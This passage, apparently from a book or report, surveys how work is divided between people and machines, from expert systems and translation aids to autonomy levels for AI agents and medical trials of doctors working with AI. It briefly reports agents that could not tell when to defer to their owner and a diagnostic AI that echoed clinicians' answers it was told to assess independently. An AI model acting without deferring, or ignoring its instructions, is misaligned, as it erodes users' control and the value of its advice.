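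Woods had already argued in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) for starting with the whole system. He described a typical expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. It asks for data and offers a solution, which the user can accept or reject. The designers have put all their effort into making the solution usually right, and the user is left with the tasks they didn't automate, typing in the data and filtering out bad answers. Some designers even proposed letting doctors enter facts the doctors considered important but the program wouldn't use, so that they would be more willing to accept its conclusions.

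Woods saw a problem for users in this arrangement. They are responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the program, but they could face serious consequences if they overrule it and are wrong. So they may accept everything, or look for reasons to reject everything. He quoted a complaint about circuit-design software that did the layout by itself but left five wires unconnected. The engineer had to finish the job without knowing why the program had put anything where it did, and so had to rethink the design from the beginning.

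Woods's remedy was to find out where the existing work goes wrong before choosing a tool. If people making diagnoses tend to fix on their first idea, a program that offers one answer may make things worse, and one that suggests alternatives may help. The measure of success is how well the person and program do together. This good advice exposes a real fault in leftover allocation, but it requires someone to study the work closely and doesn't determine in advance what the program for water-damage claims should do.

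### A place to start

Cummings, who spent more than a decade teaching engineers to consider the people who would use their systems, argued that simple schemes such as lists and levels, though imperfect, at least give engineers a way to discuss the alternatives. In Cummings's view, engineers usually have little or no training in how people behave and want clear criteria. Without such criteria, they usually prefer to automate as much as possible.

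Kaliardos and Hansman offered a way to analyse a design, but no formula for choosing one. The designer first states what the system has to achieve, and then how. Next, the designer draws the process as a diagram that separates the parts that follow explicit rules from those that don't, and marks whether the information passing between them is well defined. Finally, the designer draws boundaries between the parts people will do and those machines will do. In their words, structure "does not imply automation, but it may suggest automation". Pilots, for instance, follow written emergency procedures by hand.

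The claims office can use rules and well-defined information to decide whether the policy was in force on 3 March. Deciding whether the pipe burst suddenly takes more than that, because nobody can list everything that might be relevant, such as an old stain at the edge of a photograph. The diagram therefore gives the insurer reason to think that a program working from the form and the photographs may lack something an adjuster would notice in the house, though it doesn't show who should judge the cause.

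Cummings gives more direct advice in her own scheme. It adds expertise to Jens Rasmussen's division of behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge. The table shows her examples from flying.

| Type of reasoning | Example | Advice in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Keeping an aircraft on its heading, altitude and speed | Best candidate for automation, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rule | Finding and following the procedure for an engine warning | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
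| Knowledge | Deciding to land on the Hudson River after losing both engines | Use automation to organise and filter information |
| Expertise | Dealing with many different system failures | People reason better, but automation can help |

Uncertainty usually increases from the top of the table to the bottom, but it can also make an apparently simple task hard to automate. Planning a route only requires following rules until there is an accident the program doesn't know about. Driving is largely a skill, but Cummings thought the computer vision of 2014 would have great difficulty following a traffic officer's gestures.

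The scheme's advice on types of reasoning is outdated, because Cummings considered knowledge-based reasoning beyond computers "for now" and language models now do a good deal of it. Her emphasis on uncertainty has held up better. The model that Terven and colleagues tested became much less reliable when they switched to another collection of trivia questions, though the type of reasoning hadn't changed. For the insurer, this suggests asking how closely next year's claims will resemble the ones it used to test the program, before asking how capable the program is.

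### Levels for AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have revived levels of automation for AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user. They illustrate all five with the same model, tools and request. The user wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

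| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches, summarises reports on request and helps with code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share a plan. The agent reads reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks which topics to pursue. The user can comment, pause it or request changes, but may be unable to take over. |
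| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses its own sources and data. It interrupts the user only when it needs something like a password, or consent to the format of the report. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read a log of its activity and switch it off, but can't redirect it. |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, Feng and colleagues' level 4 agent works at level 5 when it asks for consent to a format, but at level 7 or above when it picks a dataset without asking. The choice of data probably affects the conclusions more than the choice of format does. The label "approver" therefore means little until someone decides which actions need approval, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that agents may have difficulty identifying consequential actions.

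They depart from the older allocation rules mainly by treating autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, and a weak one may run unattended on a simple job. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the same distinction with two scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what an organisation allows it to do. The first informs the second but doesn't determine it. Under comparison and leftover allocation, by contrast, a program gets a task simply because it does the task better than a person or can do it at all.

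Autonomy is hard to measure separately from capability. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Feng and colleagues propose letting an agent attempt a task alone, then adding user approvals, then consultation, and so on until it reaches a chosen success rate. But a more capable agent will need less help, so this test also depends on capability. It measures the most autonomy an agent can handle on those tasks, which may be more than its users should give it.

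Another scale, from *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025), has six levels, from 0 to 5, defined partly by whether an agent can hand over control. A level 2 agent acts alone on well-defined parts of a task, and a level 3 agent can also decide when to return control to a person. This scale therefore treats knowing when to stop as an advance, whereas the older scale ranks an agent that acts without asking above one that asks first. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) placed the agents it studied at level 2. They could send email, manage files and run commands on a computer, but they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner.

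*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) distinguishes who does a task from who may act on the result. In Co-Scientist, for example, AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, but human scientists choose which ones to test in an experiment. In the Virtual Lab, one agent directs the discussions of the others, while a human researcher sets the objective and can redirect the work. A plain division of tasks would not show that an agent assigned to be a critic can find a serious flaw in a plan but have no authority to stop it. Nobody has yet tested whether designing a project around this distinction improves the project.

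Zheng and colleagues also point out that formal authority can differ from real influence. If an agent ranks 500 hypotheses and shows the scientists ten, it has in effect rejected the other 490. An adjuster who approves the claims program's payments is in a similar position to those scientists unless she can look at the photographs, order a visit and overturn the result. The rule in Fitts's report for dividing decisions between pilots and controllers was that the best-informed person should normally decide. In the claims office, this rule would favour the program whenever the adjuster has seen only a summary. An insurer that wants her to decide has to pay for the time she needs to become well informed, which uses up part of what the program saves.

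## Should the machine finish the job, offer choices or ask as it goes?

Sometimes a program lacks only one fact, which a person can supply without making the whole decision. Suppose a clinic wants a German version of an English letter that mentions "your doctor" ten times. The German is *Ihr Arzt* for a man and *Ihre Ärztin* for a woman. Nothing in the letter shows which is right, but the clinic's translator knows the doctor and can tell the program.

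The program could guess, finish the letter and leave the translator to correct it. It could offer both forms at each mention and let the translator pick. Or it could stop at the first mention and ask whether the doctor is a man or a woman. A wrong guess means ten corrections, and offering both forms means ten clicks even if the program would have guessed right. Asking takes one answer. But if the clinic wanted the letter in French, the question would waste the translator's time, because *votre médecin* works for a man or a woman.

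### Questions that need no answer

Kay discussed such needless questions as part of the "sorcerer's apprentice" argument, named after the apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Like the statistical defense, it was an argument for building translation programs on makeshift methods. According to this argument, an incomplete theory of language is often a worse basis for a program than no theory at all, because it raises questions that the program can only partly answer, including some that didn't need answering.

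Kay's example is "The man looked at the girl with the telescope." Either the man or the girl may have the telescope. A word-for-word French translation is ambiguous in the same way, so a program gains nothing by trying to work out who has the telescope. It may even settle on the wrong answer and spoil a translation that was already adequate.

"The man looked at the girl with penetrating eyes" has the same structure, but here the translator must decide whose eyes they are. The French is *aux yeux* if they are the girl's and *de ses yeux* if they are the man's. The usual word for "with", *avec*, is wrong in both cases.

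A program would therefore save work if it could identify in advance which sentences need analysis. A missing article is not a reliable sign. "Penetrating eyes" has no "the" in front of it, but neither does "affection" in "He looked at the girl with affection", which needs no analysis. Kay concluded that the need for analysis becomes clear only afterwards. The program has to find the possible readings and check whether one translation fits them all before it can determine whether the analysis was necessary.

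### Keeping what all the readings share

Kay's remedy was to do all the analysis and ask a person only about what it leaves open:

1. Wherever the program lacks the information for a reliable choice, it follows every possibility separately.
2. For each reading, it collects all the acceptable translations, including those that differ only in their choice of synonyms.
3. If a translation appears in every collection, the program uses it, because it fits whatever the author meant.
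4. If none does, the program merges collections that overlap and keeps only the translations they share. It chooses the merges that leave the fewest and easiest decisions.
5. It asks a person about the decisions that still separate the remaining collections.

He tried this on a French sentence that he admitted was contrived, *Ils signeront le document pourvu que leur gouvernement accepte*. *Pourvu* can be a participle meaning "supplied", which would describe the document, or part of the conjunction *pourvu que*, which introduces a condition. The table shows how the English sentence could continue after "They will sign the document".

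| Reading | Possible continuations |
|---|---|
| *Pourvu* describes the document | "supplied that their government accepts"; "furnished that their government accepts"; "provided that their government accepts" |
| *Pourvu que* introduces a condition | "provided that their government accepts"; "on condition that their government accepts"; "only if their government accepts" |

Each sentence could also begin "They are going to sign", which makes six translations per reading. By a lucky coincidence, the two with "provided that" appear in both collections, so the program can use either without deciding what the French means. If they were signing a letter (*la lettre*), the participle would have to be *pourvue*, so *pourvu* could only introduce a condition.

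Merging can simplify a question even when no translation fits every reading. Suppose a sentence has three readings, which can be translated as {A, B}, {B, C} and {D} respectively. B covers the first two readings, so the person only has to choose between B and D.

The method takes a lot of computation. A passage with ten independent two-way ambiguities has 1,024 readings, and each reading has many translations. Kay remarked that supporters of the sorcerer's apprentice argument wanted the opposite, to avoid unnecessary analysis. Computation is much cheaper now, and researchers use a similar approach for ambiguous questions to chatbots. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method in which a language model generates possible interpretations, uses them to look for others it may have missed, and verifies the results.

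However, the method depends on how complete the list of readings is. A program that listed only "lawyer" for *avocat* would never ask whether it meant "avocado". A translation shared by several readings can also leave the reader with the ambiguity. This is harmless in the telescope sentence, but the parties to a contract may want someone to ask what a clause means.

### The translator's amanuensis

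Kay wanted the program to ask its questions through the translator's amanuensis, the workstation he proposed in the same report. The amanuensis would start as a good text editor, which he thought was probably the best single thing to give translators. A translator might copy the whole original into the lower window and replace it piece by piece. The program could then track which words in the translation correspond to which in the original.

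The dictionary came next. An entry would open as a short summary, and the translator could point to any part of it for more detail. If the translator looked up a word again, its entry would reopen at the same place. Translators could also amend entries, either for one document or permanently, so that colleagues with similar problems would see what they had decided.

The program would also keep notes on each document. By counting words, it could list unusually frequent terms and repeated phrases missing from the dictionary, and the translator could decide how to translate these before starting. If a term had two plausible translations, the translator could switch every linked occurrence from one to the other by pointing at a number beside it.

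The most ambitious addition was a command to translate the selected passage. Kay wanted to offer it fairly early, even if it couldn't do much at first. The translator could let the program finish and then edit the result, or ask to be consulted about certain kinds of decision, such as what a pronoun refers to. The amanuensis would have offered drafts, choices and questions, and let the translator decide when to use each.

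### Why ask early?

Kay gave three reasons why a program that consults a translator as it works should do better than one that delivers a finished draft. The first is that it can point the translator to the decisions its designers couldn't program reliably. He thought designers should work on this rather than on improving the program's guesses.

The second is that early mistakes cause later ones. If a program wrongly takes *pourvu* to mean "supplied", it next has to work out what *que* refers to, "document" or something else. No answer can be right, because *que* doesn't refer to anything in the intended sentence. Suppose a program makes five decisions in a row, each with a 90% chance of being right if all the earlier ones were, and that one mistake makes every later decision wrong. It will make 1.3 mistakes on average. If somebody corrects each mistake before the program goes on, the average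 is 0.5.

Third, the program can store the choices the translator has approved. A post-editor who corrects a term on the first page may have to correct it again on every later page. A program could instead learn from its own earlier choices, but Kay thought this would "invite disaster", because a bad guess would then affect the whole text.

Kay (1989), in *Concluding Remarks 2*, added that when a person and a machine work closely together, it can be worth giving the machine a task even if it will probably fail, because the person catches a small error before it leads to others. For example, suppose a program suggests the next word of a translation. Reading the suggestion takes half a second, and accepting it saves two seconds of typing. The program saves time on average if more than a quarter of its suggestions are right. With a finished draft, by contrast, somebody has to find the errors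 later.

In the same paper, Kay noted that machines were worst at the decisions that come up most often, such as what a pronoun refers to, and that people usually make these without noticing a problem. People find it hard to handle rare vocabulary and keep terms consistent, which machines do well. This makes frequent questions less attractive, because answering one about a pronoun would often take the translator longer than deciding what the pronoun refers to. The first of the three reasons also requires the program to recognise its doubtful cases, and confidence scores identify these only imperfectly.

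### Drafts, options and predictions

In *Interactive Assistance to Human Translators using Statistical Machine Translation Methods*, Koehn and Haddow (2009) compared several kinds of help on the same task. Ten students and staff at a university translated 194 sentences of French newspaper text into English. They translated some of the text without help, and for other parts they corrected a machine draft, clicked on likely translations shown under each word and phrase, or accepted predictions of what should come next, which the program updated as they typed. Judges fluent in both languages then decided which translations were fully fluent and had the same meaning as the original.

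| Help | Seconds per word | Sentences judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 47% |
| Machine draft to correct | 2.7 | 55% |
| Options to click on | 3.7 | 51% |
| Predictions | 3.2 | 54% |
| Options and predictions | 3.3 | 53% |

Translators worked fastest from a finished draft, and their translations were at least as good as with the other kinds of help. All ten were faster with a draft than without help. The low percentages in the last column probably reflect the judges more than the translators, since human translations had usually scored 85% to 90% on the same measure.

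Kay guessed in 1989 that simple tools close to a translator's usual way of working might double productivity on technical texts. In this experiment, people worked about 1.2 times as fast with options, about 1.4 times as fast with predictions and 1.6 times as fast with drafts. But the texts were news, and the experiment didn't include most of the tools Kay had in mind.

Results varied widely between translators. One of the slower ones went from 7.7 seconds per word to 2.7 with predictions, and the share of correct sentences rose from 35% to 61%. Another, among the best without help, typed every character even when predictions were available, but slowed from 3.2 seconds per word to 6.0. Some of this may be due to differences between the texts, but suggestions can distract people even when they don't use them.

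A later trial with professionals also slightly favoured drafts. In *Interactive Translation Prediction vs. Conventional Post-editing in Practice*, Sanchis-Trilles, Alabau and colleagues (2014) had nine experienced translators translate English news into Spanish. In the interactive version, the program revised the rest of the sentence after each keystroke. Translators pressed about 6% fewer keys but took 5% longer than with ordinary post-editing (77 seconds per segment compared with 73). Eye-tracking showed that they spent more of their attention on the translation and less on the original, perhaps because the translation kept changing.

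A version with extra features, such as coloured marks for doubtful words, took 92 seconds, yet the translators liked it better. Seven of the nine said they would have preferred to work without the basic interactive features, but only two said so about the version with the extras. Sanchis-Trilles and colleagues note that the translators already knew post-editing well, so they may have needed more practice with the new tools. But a few hours of practice made little difference, as the basic interactive version was about 8% slower than post-editing in their first session and about 7% slower in later ones.

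Predictions have since improved. *Neural Interactive Translation Prediction* (Knowles and Koehn, 2016) compared a neural network with the older method, which searched through a stored set of possible translations. The two systems produced finished translations of the same quality, but the network predicted the translator's next word correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the older method, mainly because it recovered better after a wrong prediction. This supports Kay's point about close collaboration, because a correction is only useful if the program can continue sensibly from it. In the example with half-second readings, the improvement would double the average saving, from about 0.37 seconds per word to 0.73.

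The most recent comparison favours interaction. Briva-Iglesias (2025), in *Human-centered, augmented machine translation*, followed 11 professional English-to-Spanish translators over a longer period. They preferred interactive post-editing to traditional post-editing because they felt more in control, and they reported significantly higher productivity. Their translations were more fluent and equally accurate with interactive post-editing. Better predictions and more practice may both explain why this result differs from that of the 2014 trial.

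A designer can also combine the arrangements. *IntelliCAT* (2021) tested a translation tool that supplies a draft, marks words that may be wrong and suggests replacements. Nine people took 52.9% less time with it than when translating from scratch in a word processor, though much of that saving may have come from the draft.

### Narrowing a person's choices

Translators can ignore suggestions and type something else. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people must choose from a machine's list. They had 1,600 people play a game about fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. At each step, the player puts out one burning square, and the other fires may spread. An AI agent trained on the game scores every burning square, with the best option always getting 1 and the worst 0. The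 player may choose only squares scoring within a certain margin of the best.

Suppose five squares have scores of 1, 0.95, 0.92, 0.4 and 0. With a margin of 0.1, the player can choose among the first three. With a margin of 0, the agent in effect decides alone, and with a margin of 1, the player has a free choice. (The real system also adds a small random amount to the scores, which makes it easier to find the best margin.) If one square outscores the rest by more than the margin, the player gets no choice, so the system relies on human judgement only where the agent's scores for the options are close.

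With the best margin, players did 29.65% better than players with a free choice and 2.31% better than the agent playing alone, on a measure based on how many squares caught fire. The second result is more surprising, because the agent was much better at the game than people were. The lists kept players from making their worst mistakes but still let them improve on the agent's first choice.

A list can also leave out the right answer. Suppose a translation program's first choice is right 90% of the time, and the right translation is one of its top two 98% of the time. A person who picks correctly from 95% of the pairs that contain the right answer will be right 93% of the time. If they pick correctly from only 90% of those pairs, they will be right 88% of the time, so it would be better to accept the program's first choice. Letting people type a different answer would protect against incomplete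 lists, but it would also let them overrule the program when it is right.

Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the fire game is a toy, and its players were not firefighters. The game has a fixed set of possible moves and a clear score. A translation program has to come up with the options itself, and people may disagree about which is best.

### Agents that stop to ask

None of these tools asks the person questions, but some translation programs now on the market do. In March 2025 the German company DeepL announced Clarify, a feature that asks users about such things as words with several meanings, according to The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025). It works between English and German, and users need no language expertise, according to DeepL's *Clarify* page. Danielle Saunders, a DeepL researcher, explained that the program has to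 identify an ambiguity, ask the right question about it and use the answer appropriately.

This is close to what Kay (1989) hoped for in *Machines and People in Translation*. He wanted to involve people who know the subject of a text but only one of the languages. The program would have to phrase its questions as a person would, not in its own internal terms. The clinic's receptionist can say whether the doctor is a woman, but probably can't choose between two German noun phrases.

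People seldom ask about ambiguous wording. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person told another how to arrange blocks. When it was unclear what a word referred to, the listener almost always acted on a guess, and the pair had to clear up some of the misunderstandings later. A language model given the same conversations sometimes asked at once, for example about the plane in which to mirror a structure. Guessing can be reasonable, since most guesses about wording are probably right and a misplaced block is easy to move.

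In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that decides when to call on a person. The agent divides a task into steps and turns to the person if a step needs human creativity or judgement, private information such as preferences, or permission. In the comparison version, the person led the work by chatting with the model. Both versions used GPT-4o and had the same tools. Sixteen people used both versions to plan trips, and another 16 used both to write story outlines, with 15 minutes for each attempt.

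Travel plans made with the agent that called on people averaged 86.7% for accuracy, compared with 72.7% for those made with ordinary chat. Independent raters also preferred the agent's story outlines, which had a win rate of 61% compared with 37%. Writers reported about 20% less mental effort with the agent, but the difference in effort for travel planning was not statistically significant. The agent mostly asked at points that mattered, such as whether the traveller cared more about cost or comfort.

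The questions may not account for all of the benefit, because the agent also had instructions to guide people step by step and encourage them, and some participants felt "carried along" by it. Because every attempt had the same time limit, the experiment doesn't show whether the agent saves time. It does suggest that questions are most useful when only the person knows the answer, such as whether a traveller minds an early flight.

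### What does an interruption cost?

The cost of a question includes the time it takes the person to return to other work. Let *a* be this total cost, *q* the chance that the program's guess would be wrong, *n* the number of places that depend on the guess, and *f* the time to correct each one. If somebody is going to read the finished draft anyway, asking saves time only if

*a* < *qnf*.

In the clinic's letter, ten places depend on the doctor's sex. If each correction takes five seconds and the program has an even chance of guessing right, guessing leads to 25 seconds of corrections on average. A ten-second question saves time if the translator is already at the screen, but not if the translator is busy with something else and loses a minute. If only one word depends on the answer, guessing leads to 2.5 seconds of corrections on average, so even the ten-second question wastes time. If nobody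 will read the draft, the time lost to a question should be weighed against the harm from an uncorrected error, which may justify a much longer interruption.

An agent can save time by asking several questions together. Suppose each answer takes ten seconds and each interruption adds another 50. Asking six questions together then takes less than two minutes instead of six. But some answers make later questions unnecessary. Once the translator has said that *pourvu que* introduces a condition, the agent doesn't need to ask what *que* refers to. Batches work best for questions that don't depend on one another, such as those about the list of frequent terms that the amanuensis would show before the work began.

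Kay (1997), in *Machine Translation*, acknowledged the objection that a program that keeps consulting a person may cost nearly as much as traditional translation, but he thought it would probably not apply when a document has to appear in many languages. If the clinic needs its letter in five languages that all mark the doctor's sex, wrong guesses add an average of 125 seconds of corrections, so a single question is worth asking even if it takes a minute.

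## Do people and machines together beat the better of the two?

Often a person and a program can both answer the whole question, rather than each supplying a different part, as when a doctor and a program diagnose the same patient. Suppose the doctor is right in 70% of cases, the program in 90%, and the doctor with the program's help in 80%. This is augmentation, because the doctor does better with the program than without it. Complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, would require the two together to beat the better of them working alone, and here the program alone is right more often. Most experiments on people working with AI have found augmentation without complementarity.

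### When does a second opinion help?

Suppose a doctor and a program both estimate how many days each patient will stay in hospital. Neither is too high or too low on average, but the doctor's errors have a standard deviation of 2 days and the program's of 1 day. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 4 for the doctor and 1 for the program. If their errors are independent, and the hospital gives the doctor's estimate a weight of *w* and the program's a weight of 1 − *w*, the combined estimate has a variance of

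4*w*² + (1 − *w*)².

With equal weights, the variance of the combined estimate is 1.25, so taking the average is worse than using the program alone. The best weights are 0.2 for the doctor and 0.8 for the program, which reduce the variance to 0.8. Any weight between 0 and 0.4 for the doctor gives some improvement. A doctor much less accurate than the program can therefore still improve the estimate, but the hospital has to know roughly how much less accurate the doctor is.

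Errors are often correlated, because the doctor and the program may both rely on the same misleading blood test. If the correlation is *r*, the variance increases by 4*rw*(1 − *w*).

| Correlation of errors | Variance with equal weights | Best weight for the doctor | Variance with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.125 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.00 |

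At a correlation of 0.5, the hospital should ignore the doctor's estimate. In general, the less accurate estimate becomes worthless when the correlation equals the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 1 to 2. (Above that, the best weight is negative, so the hospital should move its estimate away from the doctor's, but few people know the correlation well enough to try this.)

*Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a real case of weighting. The program estimated the probability that the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, was missing. The researchers gave the program a weight of 0.7 when they combined it with junior doctors, and 0.5 with senior ones. On one set of images, senior doctors were right 96.8% of the time alone and 98.1% with the program, which is augmentation. The program alone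 averaged 97%, slightly less than the combination, but that average covers several sets of images, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Many decisions can't be averaged. If the doctor's diagnosis is appendicitis and the program's is a kidney stone, somebody has to choose. Suppose both are right in 62 of 100 cases, only the program is right in 25, only the doctor is right in eight, and neither is right in five. The program alone gets 87 right and the doctor alone gets 70. Suppose the doctor then sees the program's answers and makes the final decision. If the doctor rightly overrules the program in all eight cases but sticks to a wrong answer in nine of the 25, they get 86 right together, one fewer than the program alone.

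Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set out formal conditions for complementarity, in which a doctor and a program together beat either alone. As long as nobody changes an answer that both agree on, the pair beats the program only if the doctor correctly overrules it more often than wrongly, and beats the doctor only if the doctor correctly switches to the program's answer more often than wrongly. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found a "dominance trap", in which a program's large lead in accuracy discourages people from correcting it. A more accurate program also leaves fewer errors to correct, so the pair beats it only if people wrongly overrule it less often.

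### The average of many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper's automated successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), uses AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the numbers. As of 26 October 2026, it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. The two sets of studies barely overlap.

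The experiments measured outcomes ranging from diagnostic accuracy to essay quality. To compare them, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
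|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, there was augmentation but not complementarity. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means that the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. The two 2026 figures can't be subtracted from each other, because most of the recent experiments didn't test the AI alone. The −0.35 comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments.

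Both 2026 figures may be somewhat exaggerated. Excluding eight outlying experiments changes −0.35 to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. Smaller experiments tended to report more augmentation, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although another test showed no sign of missing studies. The automated reading seems to have worked fairly well. An agent built on a different company's model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no wrong numbers in a sample of 30 papers.

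A bigger problem with using these averages is how much the experiments differ. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that chance differences in who took part account for only about 6% or 7% of the variation between results. The rest reflects real differences in tasks, people, AI systems and ways of working. So although the average is −0.35, people and AI together could still have beaten the better of the two in many individual cases.

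In the 2024 analysis, *g* against the better of the two was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains a lot of routine filling-in that AI can do while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice.

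In the 2026 analysis, working with AI improved people's scores over working alone most in decision tasks. This is consistent with the earlier result because the AI outperformed people by much more in decision tasks than in creative ones. Its help could therefore raise people's scores a lot, even if they would have scored higher still by always following it.

Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two also depends on which is better alone. In the 2024 analysis, *g* for this comparison was 0.46 when people were better and −0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better if they had always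 accepted the AI's answer.

If people's errors were independent of the AI's and nobody changed an answer that both agreed on, people chose correctly in about 86% of their disagreements with the AI about birds, but in only about 60% of those about reviews. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of the disagreements about reviews. Knowing a subject well apparently helps people judge when a machine is wrong about it, as well as answer questions themselves.

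How people and AI share the work may also matter. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour showed larger gains over people working alone, and the combination also did better relative to whichever of the two was better alone. Because this compares different experiments, other differences between them might explain the results.

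### Trials with doctors

Medicine has some of the best individual trials. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

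The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The trial didn't show augmentation, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, points out that it didn't rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. One possible reason for the gap is that the researchers had refined their own prompt, while the doctors had no training in writing one. The doctors may also have dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. The trial didn't test either explanation.

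*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring with 70 clinicians, but changed how they worked with the AI. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to produce its own diagnosis, compare it with the clinician's, and comment on where the two agreed and disagreed. One group saw the AI's opinion before answering and averaged 85%. The other group answered first, averaging 75% with ordinary resources, and then 82% after consulting the AI. Some of the second group's gain may come from looking at each case again, but the trial is good evidence of augmentation.

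The results from Everett and colleagues are not evidence of complementarity, because neither group of clinicians scored significantly differently from the AI alone. The paper gives the AI's median score, 90%, but its mean of 87% is the fairer comparison with the clinicians' averages. Consulting the AI also did some harm. In the group that answered before consulting it, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

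The group that answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's view, but it doesn't seem to have done so. In a sample of cases, its answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen any. So showing the AI a first opinion probably made its errors more like the clinician's, which makes its second opinion less valuable.

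Newer trials have mostly found larger gains for doctors. In Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues' *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, named up to three possible diagnoses for difficult kidney cases. They included the right one 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time after seeing GPT-5's suggestions. GPT-5 alone included it 77.1% of the time.

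The doctors with AI had also answered before they saw its suggestions, so we can count the cases where they did worse than GPT-5. In 178 cases, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Their own first answers were right in only 69 cases, too few to make up for these 93 even if GPT-5 had been wrong in all 69. Only one of the 69 right answers became wrong after they saw the suggestions. Their first answers were right only 25.4% of the time, much less often than those of the doctors without AI, perhaps because they knew help was coming. Comparing their answers before and after the suggestions would therefore have exaggerated the benefit of AI.

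Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors who had taken a course in using AI scored 71.4% with it, while those without it scored 42.6%.

In Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro's *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI listened and displayed suggestions. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's three diagnoses 74.6% of the time with the AI and 62.3% without it. When the AI's leading suggestions were wrong, doctors who could see them gave a diagnosis that matched them in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. This difference may be due to chance, but it could also reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is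 wrong.

The doctors without AI in the Spanish study couldn't look anything up, and those in the kidney trial had no competing resources either. The comparison group in Goh and colleagues' trial had its usual references. This may be one reason the newer gains are larger.

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary practice by using the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with help from Google's medical model AMIE. Specialists who didn't know which assessment was assisted preferred the assisted one in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. The trial didn't compare either group with AMIE alone, so it is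 evidence only that cardiologists do better with AMIE than without it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor and an AI may agree because they have looked at the same evidence. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the probability is 83.1%. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on an X-ray and always flag the same patients, the probability is still 6.5%.

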